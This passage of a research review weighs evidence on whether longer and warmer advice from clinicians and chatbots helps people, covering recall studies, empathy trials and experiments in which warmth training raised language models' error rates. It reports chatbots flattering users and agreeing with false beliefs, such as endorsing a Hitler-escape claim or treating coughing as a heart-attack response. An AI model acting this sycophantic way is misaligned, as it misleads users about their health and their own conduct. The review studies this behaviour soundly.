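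There was strong evidence that length raised confidence. The data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations differed in their effect on confidence as if they did not (a Bayes factor of 25). When long explanations were compared with bare answers, the data on the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones were about four times as likely if there was no difference (a Bayes factor of 0.23).

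These long explanations gave reasons, so they were not pure padding. But few participants were experts, and the researchers had chosen questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants therefore often read fluent reasons for a wrong answer. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time.

A few accurate words about a model's certainty helped readers judge its answers more than extra length did. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the models assigned the right one a higher internal probability about 75% to 78% of the time. On the same measure, people who read the ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%. Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the stated certainty matched the model's internal probability. People judged the answers better in those cases, but their own answers to the questions were no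 more accurate.

### Reading and remembering the answer

An extra fact is useful only to a reader who reaches it and understands it. Burns (2026), in *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, gave two chatbots 100 questions in May 2025 that physicians had answered on a telehealth site. Answers averaged 889 words from Gemini 2.0 Flash, 477 from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and 194 from the physicians. At 240 words a minute, the average Gemini answer takes nearly four minutes to read and the average physician answer less than one. Some of the extra words were disclaimers. Gemini said that it was not a doctor, or something similar, in 58% of its answers, and ChatGPT in 10%.

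The chatbots' answers were also harder to read, according to a formula that counts words, sentences and syllables. Gemini's answers were at a US grade level of 11.3, ChatGPT's at 9.9 and the physicians' at 9.2, while the American Medical Association recommends sixth grade or below for patient materials. Burns did not test whether anybody understood the answers. Lay participants in the study by Shekar and colleagues found AI answers easier to understand than doctors', but those answers were only about 40 words long.

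Research on doctors' advice shows that forgetting limits the value of a fuller answer. Selic, Svab and colleagues (2011), in *What factors affect patients' recall of general practitioners' advice?*, followed 250 patients at a Slovenian practice who each had one health problem and received one to four spoken instructions. All of them could repeat every instruction within a minute of leaving the doctor, but by their next visit, an average of 47 days later, 80 had forgotten some of the advice.

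| Instructions given | Patients | Forgot at least one | Average number remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 5% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 130 | 17% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 80 | 53% | 2.4–2.5 |
| 4 | 21 | 71% | 2.9–3.3 |

The last column is calculated from the published counts. It gives ranges because nine patients forgot two instructions, and the counts do not show which groups those patients were in. Selic and colleagues recommend giving no more than one or two instructions at a time. But patients who received more instructions also remembered more in total, so the advice makes most sense when every instruction is essential.

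Experiments with longer lists show a similar pattern. In *Recalling and Intending to Enact Health Recommendations*, McDonald, McDonald and colleagues (2017) asked how many recommendations a health message should contain. Their 459 participants saw between 2 and 20, each about 33 words long, according to Weeter (2017) in *Researchers*, a University of Illinois news article. With longer lists, people remembered and intended to follow more recommendations but a smaller share of the total. Jack McDonald gave rough figures of 3 out of 4, 5 out of 10 and 7 out of 14 in an article from the American Association for Physician Leadership. A long list therefore suits someone who wants to lose weight and could start with any of several changes better than it suits the person with the head injury, who may forget the very sign that appears.

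Extra statements may also make people forget others. *Patient-Reported Use of Personalized Video Recordings to Improve Neurosurgical Patient-Provider Communication* cites an early review by Ley, in which 81.8% of patients remembered everything after two statements, but only 3.0% did after seven or more. Some decline is inevitable because there is more to forget, but if patients had remembered each statement as reliably as they did with two, about half would have remembered all seven. Patients who received more statements may have been sicker or more anxious, which could explain part of the gap.

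In *Does information structuring improve recall of discharge information?* (2021), Siegrist, Mata and colleagues recorded Swiss physicians talking to 196 emergency patients who were going home after chest or abdominal pain. The physicians made an average of 39 statements, of which patients could repeat 10.3 straight afterwards, 6.5 a week later and 5.5 after a month. For every ten extra statements physicians made, patients remembered 1.6 more at first and 0.6 more after a week. After a month the difference was about 0.3 and no longer statistically significant. Patients whose physicians had mentioned warning signs could repeat 1.4 statements about those signs at first and 0.8 a week later.

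How a physician organized the information also mattered. Siegrist and colleagues had trained some of the physicians to announce their topics and then go through them in order, and others in empathy. Both groups of physicians said about the same amount. Patients of the physicians trained in structuring remembered 11.0 statements at first, compared with 9.7 in the empathy group. This difference had disappeared a week later, but they reported following more recommendations over the month (1.8 against 1.2). *Effects of Physicians' Information Giving on Patient Outcomes* reviews an experiment in which similar structuring raised students' recall by 17%, and by 42% among those who knew least about medicine. Chatbots often use headings and lists, which may give their longer answers some of the same benefit. Their answers are also written, so a person who forgets something can look it up.

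People don't always use the answer they have on screen. Wu and colleagues randomly varied whether 101 physicians could use GPT-5.4 on NOHARM cases. The physicians wrote better plans with access to it than without, but they often left out appropriate actions it had suggested. If they had included all its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's own advice. Patients may use even less of a long answer, because they know less about which suggestions matter.

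No 2026 experiment seems to have given people the same AI health advice at different lengths and then tested what they understood or decided. The closest may be a trial by Sehgal (2025), which randomly assigned 930 vaccine-hesitant parents to no message, official public health materials or one of two chatbots, one of which was instructed to keep its replies short and conversational. The trial measured whether parents intended to have their children vaccinated against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, but intentions don't show how much the parents understood. The Oxford trial in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) tested the decisions of 1,298 people, but it compared chatbots with other sources of help, not long answers with short ones.

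## Do patients of warmer clinicians get better?

On average, patients of warmer clinicians report feeling slightly better than other patients do. There is much less evidence that warmth improves outcomes that can be measured without asking the patient, such as blood pressure. In a large recent trial, patients whose practitioners had trained in empathy did no better than other patients, but they also didn't find their practitioners more empathetic.

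### How warmth could help

Researchers have proposed that a clinician's manner could affect a patient's health by leading the patient to expect recovery, as well as through the disclosure, adherence and calm described earlier. Howick, Mittoo and colleagues (2020) discuss versions of all four mechanisms in *A price tag on clinical empathy?* and call them "somewhat speculative".

In the interview study *Exploring patient views of empathic optimistic communication for osteoarthritis in primary care*, one participant said of a friendly, respectful clinician in a film that "you felt you could talk to her". Calm may also reduce pain.

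Expectation depends on optimism as well as kindness. A clinician who sounds confident in a treatment may lead the patient to expect it to work. Hughes, Vennik and colleagues (2022) explain in *Clinician views on optimism and empathy in primary care consultations* that this expectation could relieve symptoms directly, as a placebo does, or encourage the patient to do things that help.

These mechanisms should affect different outcomes. A correct diagnosis, or taking tablets every day, should improve test results and survival as well as how patients feel. Calm and optimism will probably affect what patients report first, but patients who liked their clinician may also describe the same symptoms as milder.

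### The 19% figure

Articles on bedside manner, such as the one by Hughes and colleagues, often state that poor communication by physicians is associated with a 19% higher risk that patients won't follow their treatment. The figure comes from *Physician communication and patient adherence to treatment* (2009), a meta-analysis of 106 correlational studies by Zolnierek and DiMatteo. If 25 in 100 patients of good communicators didn't follow their treatment, a 19% higher risk would mean that about 30 in 100 patients of poor communicators didn't.

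A correlation can't show that the communication caused the difference, and patients' behavior may partly affect how clinicians communicate. Hughes and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors, nurses and physiotherapists in England, who said they found it easier to empathize with patients willing to help themselves than with patients who kept returning with the same problem without having followed the advice. So doctors may be less warm toward some patients because those patients didn't follow the treatment. Good communication also includes clear instructions, which could improve adherence without any warmth.

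*The effect of physician-patient collaboration on patient adherence in non-psychiatric medicine* (2009) pooled 48 studies and found that patients who collaborated better with their physicians also followed their treatment better, but the average effect size was only 0.145.

Zolnierek and DiMatteo also analyzed 21 experiments, some of which trained physicians to communicate better. These experiments are stronger evidence of cause. *A price tag on clinical empathy?* mentions a 62% figure for adherence that probably comes from these experiments and probably refers to the odds of adhering. If half of patients would have adhered without the training, 62% higher odds would mean that about 62% adhered with it. That would be a considerable gain, but it would come from communication training in general, and warmth may account for little of it.

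### Adding warmth to a sham treatment

*Components of placebo effect* (Kaptchuk, Kelley and colleagues, 2008) tested the effect of a practitioner's manner. The experiment randomly assigned 262 adults with irritable bowel syndrome to three groups. One group stayed on a waiting list, and the other two had sham acupuncture twice a week, with needles that retract into the handle instead of piercing the skin.

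In one sham group, the first conversation lasted less than five minutes. The acupuncturist said that this was a scientific study and that they had been told not to talk with patients. In the other, the first visit lasted 45 minutes. The acupuncturist asked about the patient's symptoms, life and understanding of the illness, listened actively, expressed sympathy and spoke confidently about the treatment. The table shows the results after three weeks.

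| | Waiting list | Sham treatment, little contact | Sham treatment, warm practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients reporting adequate relief | 28% | 44% | 62% |
| Patients reporting moderate or substantial improvement | 3% | 20% | 37% |
| Average fall in symptom score (0–500) | 30 | 42 | 82 |
| Average gain in quality of life (0–100) | 3.6 | 4.1 | 9.3 |

Among patients with a warm practitioner, 61% had their symptom score fall by at least 50 points, which reliably indicates improvement. The warm-practitioner group did significantly better on all four main measures than patients who had the same sham treatment with little contact.

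Expectation and calm are more likely explanations for this difference than disclosure and adherence, which probably explain little of it. The acupuncturists placed the needles at predetermined points whatever the patient told them, and they were not allowed to teach patients to relax or educate them about the illness. After six weeks, 84% of the patients with a warm practitioner thought they had received genuine acupuncture, compared with 56% of those who had little contact.

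The experiment can't show how much the warmth itself contributed, because it came with about 40 extra minutes of attention and with signs of expertise, such as the practitioner saying they had had good results with the illness. *When Your Doctor "Gets It" and "Gets You"* describes the treatment that worked best as a mixture of warmth and competence. The comparison was also with an unusually distant practitioner, so making an ordinary doctor a little kinder would probably do less.

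All the outcomes were self-reported. Patients gave their answers to nurses who didn't know which group they were in, not to the acupuncturist who had been kind to them. But there was no objective measure of the syndrome's severity, and Kaptchuk and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the patients' bowels had changed or the patients were paying less attention to their symptoms. In the asthma trial described earlier, where researchers could measure breathing, patients reported almost as much relief from a dummy inhaler as from a real one, but the dummy improved their lung function much less.

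### What the pooled trials show

*Effects of empathic and positive communication in healthcare consultations* (Howick, Moscrop and colleagues, 2018) combined seven randomized trials of more empathic consultations, including the sham acupuncture trial. The average effect size was −0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.32 to −0.03), where negative means patients did better. *Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations* (Smith, Bishop and colleagues, 2020) lists the seven trials separately.

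| Clinicians | Self-reported outcome | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| US acupuncturists giving sham treatment | Irritable bowel syndrome | −0.52 |
| British general practitioners | Satisfaction with the consultation | −0.35 |
| French general practitioners | Osteoarthritis pain | −0.19 |
| Japanese oncologists giving bad news | Distress | −0.16 |
| Swedish interviewers talking to nurses with back pain | Pain | −0.13 |
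| French anesthetists before surgery | Anxiety | −0.02 |
| British practitioners giving real or sham acupuncture | Pain | 0.16 |

The second-largest effect was on satisfaction, which is a rating and not a health outcome. Without that trial and the one by Kaptchuk and colleagues, the remaining five average about −0.07. This is only a rough check, because it weights small and large trials equally, but it suggests that two rather unusual results account for much of the benefit.

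*A price tag on clinical empathy?* found that more empathic care reduced pain by an average of only 0.05 in three trials with 1,067 patients, which was not statistically significant. It raised satisfaction by an average of 0.26 in four trials with 955 patients. If both averages are right, empathy improved patients' opinion of their care more than it reduced their pain, as we would expect if warmth inflated ratings. But both estimates are uncertain, and they come from partly different trials.

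The trials did not test kindness alone. Smith and colleagues found that the most common element of the training was how to explain treatments, which appeared in five of the seven, while a friendly manner appeared in four. The French general practitioners also had a handout for patients. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from better information. The same possibility is one reason it is hard to explain why people prefer chatbots' answers.

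The evidence for optimism is stronger. Howick and colleagues found 22 trials in which clinicians tried to create positive expectations. The effect size was −0.43 in the 18 that reported psychological outcomes, mostly pain. In the 11 that reported physical outcomes, such as lung function and length of hospital stay, it was −0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.32 to −0.05). So encouraging patients to expect recovery may affect physical outcomes as well as the symptoms they report. But a clinician can be optimistic without being warm, so these trials don't show that sympathy would have the same physical effects.

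Kelley, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2014) used stricter criteria in *The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes*. They excluded trials that measured only satisfaction or adherence, and trials that gave one group more time with the clinician, which would rule out the trial by Kaptchuk and colleagues. The remaining 13 trials had an average effect size of 0.11 in favor of a better relationship (p = 0.02). An effect that small means a random patient from the better-relationship group would do better than one from the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

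A small effect can still be worth having. Kelley and colleagues point out that aspirin's effect on heart attacks over five years is only 0.06 on the same scale. But aspirin prevents a specific and serious event, while their average of 0.11 combines blood pressure, weight and smoking with pain, distress and quality of life. They do not report separate averages for objective and self-reported outcomes, so we can't tell from it whether warmth improves physical health.

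The effect also reflects more than warmth. Only one of the 13 trials tested empathic care itself. Six taught communication skills, and three used motivational interviewing, a way of helping people find their own reasons to change. In eight trials, the patients or clinicians also got something else that might have helped, such as written health advice or monthly reports on the physicians' performance. Kelley and colleagues regarded only the other five as pure tests of the patient-clinician relationship.

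### Talking in Primary Care

The Talking in Primary Care trial was a much larger test of empathy training than most of these. Bishop, Becque and colleagues (2025) report it in *Clinical and cost-effectiveness of communication skills e-learning for primary care practitioners*. They randomly assigned 53 general practices in England and Wales to either an online course in empathy and realistic optimism or usual care. The trial involved 1,682 patients and 233 practitioners, including doctors, nurses and physiotherapists. Of the 115 practitioners offered the course, 111 completed all its main modules, spending an average of 81 minutes on it.

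Patients did not know that the trial involved communication training, and practitioners did not know which patients were taking part. Of the patients, 806 had muscle or joint pain that they rated at least 4 out of 10, and the other 876 had come for other reasons. Patients answered questionnaires for six months. These are some of the averages for the patients with pain.

| | Usual care | Trained practitioners |
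|---|---|---|
| Pain before the consultation (0–10) | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Pain after one week (0–10) | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Pain after six months (0–10) | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Practitioner's empathy (10–50) | 39.6 | 39.2 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Intention to follow the advice (1–7) | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Anxiety (0–21) | 7.2 | 7.7 |

After adjustment, pain over the six months was 0.06 points higher among patients of trained practitioners (97.5% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.31). This interval excludes a difference of about one point, which Bishop and colleagues regarded as the smallest that would matter to patients. It also excludes a reduction as large as the average effect in the 2018 review, which would be about 0.3 to 0.4 points on this scale.

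The training did not significantly improve enablement, meaning how able patients felt to cope with their health. The difference was 0.17 on a seven-point scale for patients with pain (97.5% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.40) and −0.12 for the others (95% confidence interval −0.32 to 0.07). Serious adverse events were about as common with trained practitioners as with untrained ones.

The trained practitioners felt they had improved. On a scale from 0 to 10, their confidence in expressing empathy was 0.78 points higher than the other group's after eight weeks and still 0.63 points higher after 34 weeks. Their patients did not notice a difference. The adjusted difference in how empathetic patients found their practitioners was −0.49 on the 40-point range (95% confidence interval −2.82 to 1.84), and patients rated the practitioners' optimism the same in both groups. The trial therefore shows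 that this course did not help patients, but it provides little evidence on whether patients would benefit from warmth they noticed.

Bishop and colleagues consider several reasons for the result. Practitioners may not have applied what the course taught, although they described using it. An earlier course that did raise patients' satisfaction required practitioners to film their consultations and study the recordings. This course made filming optional, and only three practitioners did it. The practitioners who volunteered may also have been good communicators already, leaving less room for improvement, but their empathy scores were close to the average of 40.5 in a review of 64 earlier studies.

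Only about 38% of eligible practitioners in each practice took part, so some patients may have seen untrained colleagues later, but that would not explain the lack of benefit in the first week. Long-lasting pain may also be hard to change in a ten-minute consultation. Interviews suggested that the struggle to get an appointment or a referral may have soon undone the effect of a pleasant consultation.

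Bishop and colleagues still conclude that the course is probably cost-effective, with a 97% probability for patients with pain. It cost £0.42 per patient, so even a tiny benefit would justify it. But they based this estimate on small differences in health care costs and quality of life that were not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that patients benefited.

### Satisfied patients and death

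One well-known study looked at an objective outcome, death, and found that it was more common among satisfied patients. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) followed 36,428 US adults for an average of 3.9 years, during which 1,396 died. The death rate was 26% higher in the most satisfied quarter than in the least satisfied quarter (hazard ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.53), after adjustment for health, income, insurance and other factors. Four of the five satisfaction questions were about communication, such as whether doctors listened carefully and showed respect.

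Fenton and colleagues suggested that doctors might please patients by agreeing to unnecessary drugs, tests or procedures, some of which do harm. In the larger sample of 51,946 people from which these adults came, the most satisfied patients did have 9.1% higher spending on prescription drugs and 12% higher odds of a hospital stay. The hazard ratio rose to 1.44 when the researchers excluded people with poor health and several chronic diseases, so the result probably isn't explained by sicker patients depending more on their doctors and rating them higher.

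Other researchers doubted that satisfaction had caused the deaths. In *Satisfied to Death*, Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012) proposed several methodological explanations. Hays (2016) argued in a presentation that the effect was implausibly large, because it would make a good experience of care more dangerous than a major chronic illness. Hays also noted that more than half of the patients with the best experiences reported worse ones a year later, and that over half of the deaths came more than two years after the survey.

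According to Hays, better care could have prevented only 21% of the deaths. If satisfaction had affected only preventable deaths, they would have had to more than double to raise the overall rate by 26%. Satisfaction could have affected other deaths too, because an unnecessary operation could also kill someone who was untreatable or not very ill. But the size of the required increase makes an unmeasured difference between satisfied and dissatisfied patients a more likely explanation.

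In contrast, *A price tag on clinical empathy?* cites an observational study of people with diabetes in which more empathic care was associated with 50% lower mortality. It warns that healthier patients may be more sociable and easier to empathize with, and more likely to do well anyway. Neither this correlation nor the earlier one is good evidence that a doctor's manner lengthens or shortens lives.

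### From the clinic to text

A written answer lacks some of what makes a clinician seem warm. Four of the seven empathy trials taught nonverbal behavior, such as nodding or leaning forward. *Unlikely Storyteller*, a 2026 paper on medical advice from language models, points out that text has to convey empathy almost entirely through wording. The Talking in Primary Care trial excluded patients who consulted only in writing, so it provides no direct evidence about text.

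Empathy and good patient reports go together even when patients can't see the clinician. In *Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations*, patients who rated their doctor's empathy highly had about six times the odds of reporting good enablement, both by telephone and face to face. Their odds of being satisfied were 20 times as high by telephone and 36 times as high face to face. However, the same patients rated both the empathy and the outcomes, and associations this strong may mean that they answered every question according to their general impression of the doctor. Telephone patients could also still hear the doctor's tone of voice, which written answers lack.

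Some of the four mechanisms probably carry over to chatbots better than others. A frightened person can find a written answer calming. People may also tell a chatbot something embarrassing, but a clinician can examine them or prescribe treatment as well as give advice. Expectation may be harder to reproduce, because the acupuncturists could tell patients they had treated the illness successfully before, and a chatbot can't truthfully say that. The 45 minutes a practitioner spent with patients may itself have shown them that someone cared, whereas a chatbot can produce a sympathetic paragraph in seconds.

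Trials of clinicians may in one respect underestimate how much warm text can help. The online course made no difference to the empathy patients perceived, while lay raters in the study by Ruben and colleagues found a chatbot's replies clearly more empathetic than physicians'. If perceived empathy helps, a chatbot could have a larger effect than the course did, but nobody measured whether those replies made anyone healthier. Training a chatbot to be warmer also risks changing the accuracy of its advice. That risk is smaller for doctors, who presumably remember just as much medicine after learning to sound kinder.

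## Does making a chatbot warmer change the accuracy of its advice?

Training a chatbot to sound warmer can make its advice less accurate. In the main experiment, warm versions of five models made more mistakes than the originals, especially when users were sad or had stated a false belief. But later work suggests that the loss of accuracy depends on how developers make the chatbot warm, and that rewording a finished answer to sound warmer is less risky than training the model to be warm.

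This makes it harder to test whether warmth helps people. Suppose researchers gave half their patients a warm chatbot and half a neutral one, and the first group fared worse. The warm tone might have reassured those patients too much, or the warm chatbot might have given them worse advice. To test tone alone, the researchers would have to word the same answer in two ways without changing the facts.

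### Five models trained to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested warmer versions of Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o, all of which are now well behind the best models. They made these versions by supervised fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on examples of the replies it should give. The examples came from 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o rewrote the 3,667 replies in them to be more empathetic, validating and informal, under instructions to keep the exact meaning and facts. The researchers checked 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

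Both versions of each model then answered questions from four standard tests covering general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), disinformation, and medicine (MedQA). Ibrahim and colleagues reworded the medical exam questions to sound like a user's, so that "a 15-year-old boy presents with" became "My brother, a 15-year-old". GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its grades against human ones.

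The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. Across all the tests, warm training added 7.4 points on average. Ibrahim and colleagues also give a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above all of these averages and so presumably describes particular models in the conditions where warm training raised error rates most.

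To create such conditions, the researchers added a sentence or two to each question.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference on their own. Warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to agree with a false belief, a form of sycophancy (agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy). But sycophancy explains only part of the 11-point gap in errors. The gap was about 7 points when users stated no belief, so the false belief added about 4.

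In an example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026), a user asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina. The original model replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm version invited the user to explore the question together and said that declassified American documents supported the idea. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a web page about the same study, says most models will call the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack a hoax, but a warmer one might answer that "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack". A person who took that as encouragement might cough instead of calling an ambulance.

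### Whether warmth caused the errors

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the tone of the training examples, so Ibrahim and colleagues looked for causes other than warmth. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest, Llama-8b, lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did. The training had therefore not made most of the models less capable in general.

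Length did not explain the extra errors either. The warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and longer replies tended to contain fewer errors. But the error rate fell by only 0.32 percentage points per 100 additional characters, so the 143-character difference would account for about half a point. After adjustment for length, warm training still added 7.0 points to the error rate.

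In the most informative control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o to be cold, using the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 below, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. So training on these conversations did not in itself make the models less accurate. However, training on direct replies may also help a model correct users, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap between the warm and cold models came from warmth itself.

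Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argued in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the missing control was training on the same conversations with the original replies. They trained three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, using either the original wording or a warm one. These are the average percentages of correct answers across the three models, calculated from the published scores.

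| Test | Before training | Trained on original wording | Trained on warm wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 56 | 49 | 50 |
| TruthfulQA | 76 | 69 | 71 |
| MedQA | 64 | 59 | 59 |

On average, accuracy fell about as much with the original wording as with the warm wording. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall to a mismatch between the long chats used in training and the tests, which were mostly single questions. But results varied by model. On TriviaQA, Llama and Qwen scored 4 points lower with the warm wording than with the original, while DeepSeek scored 9 points higher.

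This weakens the case against warmth, but both studies could be right. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, and small models may lose general ability more easily, as Llama-8b did in the earlier study. The cold control used larger models, and the training itself did them little harm. Shi and colleagues also made TruthfulQA and MedQA multiple-choice, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had the models write their answers freely. Warmth may affect accuracy more when a model has to tell someone they are wrong than when it only has to pick an option.

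### Asking a model to be warm

Developers can also make a chatbot warmer without training, by putting instructions in its system prompt, the text a model receives before the conversation starts. When Ibrahim and colleagues tried this on three models, accuracy again tended to fall, but by less than with training and not on every test. The largest drops were 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, both when the user had stated a false belief.

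Shi and colleagues also found mixed effects. A prompt that asked for warmth everywhere reduced GPT-4o-mini's TriviaQA score from 73% to 62%. The same prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics score from 39% to 65% but lowered its medical reasoning score from 43% to 22%. The mathematics score may have risen because the prompt's detailed instructions helped the model to reason. GPT-4o-mini scored highest on TriviaQA with a prompt that asked it to respond warmly to emotional content and directly to factual content.

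### Agreement and friendly wording

People seem to like sycophancy, according to *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), so low ratings might not expose it. The researchers first tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The most popular human reply was that visitors were supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and called the lack of cans unfortunate.

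Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds.

Participants rated replies that took their side 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the two experiments that measured and reported an increase in trust in the AI, they were also 13% more inclined to use it again. But they felt more in the right, by 2.04 points on a seven-point scale in the first imagined dispute and by 1.04 in the real conversations. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends, by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in their dispute, 50% of those who had read a supportive reply apologized or admitted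 fault, compared with 75% of the others.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), found that people preferred replies that left them less willing to repair a relationship, which looks like rating inflation. But the experiments compared a chatbot instructed to treat users' actions as justified with one instructed to treat them as unjustified, and included no neutral reply. Some users in the real conflicts had probably done nothing wrong, and the critical chatbot may have made them too ready to apologize. The live experiment also measured what people intended to do and didn't check whether they did it.

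The first experiment also varied tone, using GPT-4o to reword each reply to sound like a close friend while keeping the content the same. The friendlier wording did not significantly change how right people felt, how willing they were to make amends or how highly they rated the reply's quality. Agreeing with people did raise the quality ratings. Friendlier wording affected only their trust in the AI's integrity, and that effect depended on whether the reply took their side. With 804 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and people may care more about tone when they are frightened about their health than when they are imagining a quarrel.

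### Keeping warmth and accuracy

One way to protect accuracy is to settle the content first and then make the wording kinder. Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026), in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, had models reword physicians' answers and also write empathetic answers of their own. As expected, the reworded answers stayed closest to the physicians' meaning, with an average similarity of up to 0.93 out of a maximum of 1, since the models were working from the physicians' text. Patients preferred the reworded answers for their clarity and emotional tone.

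Barone and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity score does not reliably detect wrong doses or omissions. A version that changed 5 mg to 50 mg might still score highly, so someone would have to check the facts separately. The reworded answers were also easier to read, so patients were not judging warmth alone.

Training a model on warm, accurate examples doesn't guarantee that its answers will be accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models on replies that were supposed to keep all the original facts, and the models still made more errors on new questions. The choice of examples may help. When Shi and colleagues used 4,803 warm examples drawn from tasks like those in their tests, average scores on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA stayed within about a point of the original models' scores. But training on similar questions may have hidden some of the loss of accuracy caused by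 warmth. All three models also did worse, by 9 to 23 points, on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says at other times.

Shi and colleagues also tried matching the tone to the task, using warm examples for emotional support, professional ones for medicine and firm ones for users who wanted agreement. All three models trained this way did better on the honesty test than those trained to be warm everywhere, but they generally sounded less empathetic. Rewarding a model directly for empathy reduced its factual recall and honesty, though the researchers tried this only once, on one small model.

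Another method changes the users' messages in the training conversations. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) made these messages more skeptical and blunt, and paired them with warm, calming replies. Four small models trained on these conversations remained warm and complied with fewer harmful requests than models given ordinary warm training. However, their scores on a general knowledge test fell modestly, and Cheung and Yang did not test the accuracy of the models' advice.

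Nobody seems to have repeated the warm-training experiment on a current leading model. The closest evidence is in *FIGS*, where Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, without retraining them. A simulated user pressed each model for unjustified agreement, praise or help over ten turns, and an AI judge scored whether the model was sycophantic. In separate scenarios, the judge scored whether the model responded properly to the user's feelings.

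Pulipaka and colleagues found that, with an ordinary prompt, the models they tested were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the scenarios designed to test for sycophancy. A prompt that put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate from 64% to 7%, but raised the share of scenarios in which it handled feelings badly from 5.5% to 42%. The researchers then wrote a prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth. With this prompt, Gemini was sycophantic in 25% of scenarios and hardly ever handled feelings badly. The same prompt reduced GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy from 27% to 8%, also without making it colder. The researchers tuned the prompt on their own test, so it may work less well elsewhere, and resisting pressure is only one part of giving accurate advice.

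### When extra errors outweigh extra adherence

A warm chatbot could make more mistakes and still do more good if enough people followed advice they would otherwise have ignored. The earlier adherence calculation can show how many people that would take. Suppose again that right advice does 1 unit of good for a person who follows it and wrong advice does 3 units of harm. The figures below are invented, although the 7-point loss of accuracy is close to the average that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

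| | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot trained to be warm | Neutral chatbot's answers, reworded kindly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that is right | 90% | 83% | 90% |
| People who follow it | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Average gain per person | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

The warm chatbot's advice is still worth following, because each follower gains 0.83 − 0.51 = 0.32 on average. But half of the people would have followed the neutral chatbot's advice and gained an average of 0.60 each. Their smaller gains with the warm chatbot lower the overall average by 0.14, while the extra followers raise it by only 0.03. The warm chatbot would match the neutral one only if 94% of people followed its advice. If wrong advice meant a loss of 1 instead of 3, about 61% would be enough.

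## Do people who take health and personal advice from AI fare better?

People often follow a chatbot's advice, but it is less clear that they do better as a result. In a large British trial, most people said they had followed an AI's personal advice, yet a few weeks later they felt no better than people who had chatted with it about hobbies. People who used chatbots to assess medical scenarios made no better decisions than people who used other sources. The best evidence of benefit comes from an app with an AI chatbot, which improved the mental health of distressed women in Mexico for six months. None of these trials randomly varied the length or warmth of the AI's answers, so they can't show whether either one helped.

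### Following advice and feeling better

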